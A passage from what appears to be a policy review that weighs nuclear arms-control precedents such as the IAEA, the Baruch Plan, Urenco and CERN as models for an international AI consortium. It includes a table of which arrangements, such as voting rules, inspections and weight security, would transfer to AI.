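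The sceptics raise several of the objections above. Kaushik argues, as do Klyman and Piliero, that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology while AI has uses throughout the economy. Stewart stresses that software is hard to detect. Sepasspour adds that AI is developing quickly and unpredictably. Boudreaux and colleagues point to disagreement about the risks of AI, whereas nobody could dismiss the risks of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

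Mauricio Baker is more hopeful about the problem of checking AI. He argues from the history of arms control that governments could make this no harder than checks they have managed before, if they focus on chips and develop the methods in advance.

Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two cases differ, because it provides concepts such as deterrence, makes ambitious plans easier to discuss, and shows what to avoid. Boudreaux, for example, concludes from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not accept an agreement that locks in one country's lead. He adds that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and he expects no similar agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would be.

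This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but not to copy its institutions. The review also left out works that did not engage closely with a nuclear case or make recommendations for AI. Researchers who think the analogy is useless would seldom write one that met these criteria, so the sample probably makes the analogy look more useful than it is.

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" also point to weak enforcement, which is a problem for uranium as well. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates the IAEA's accountability as strong but notes that enforcement depends on the Security Council, where a permanent member can protect an ally. Iran's case took decades to produce consequences. Joint owners could act faster because they can stop paying, recall their engineers or withhold parts without waiting for the Council.

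### What carries over

| Arrangement | Precedent | Does it transfer to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Capped votes and double majorities | Intelsat, EuroHPC | Yes |
| Interim terms, with a firm end date added | Intelsat | Yes |
| Contracts or components in return for payment | ESA, ITER | Yes, although in-kind supply may be too slow |
| Companies as shareholders under a treaty | Urenco | Yes |
| Use without access to the design | Centrifuge plants in France and New Mexico | Only if the weights are secure |
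| Regular accounting by inspectors | IAEA safeguards | Only with chips that report their use, or inspectors on site |
| Protection through mutual dependence | The space station | Only if partners can withhold something that matters within days |
| A reserve for members that are cut off | The fuel bank | Only with encrypted copies of the weights and spare chips |
| A ban on military work | CERN | No |
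| Finding a theft by checking the stock | IAEA safeguards | No |

The arrangements that transfer directly to AI cover money and decisions, which depend little on what the facility makes. Those that need technical support are all meant to control who can use the model or the machines, and the technology for this is mostly unfinished. Encryption protects stored weights, but whoever controls the machines while a model is running has the best chance of copying it. Scher and colleagues would rely on inspectors at first because the chips they want do not yet exist. A consortium founded now would have to put people from several countries inside the data centre and trust them to notice what the hardware cannot detect.
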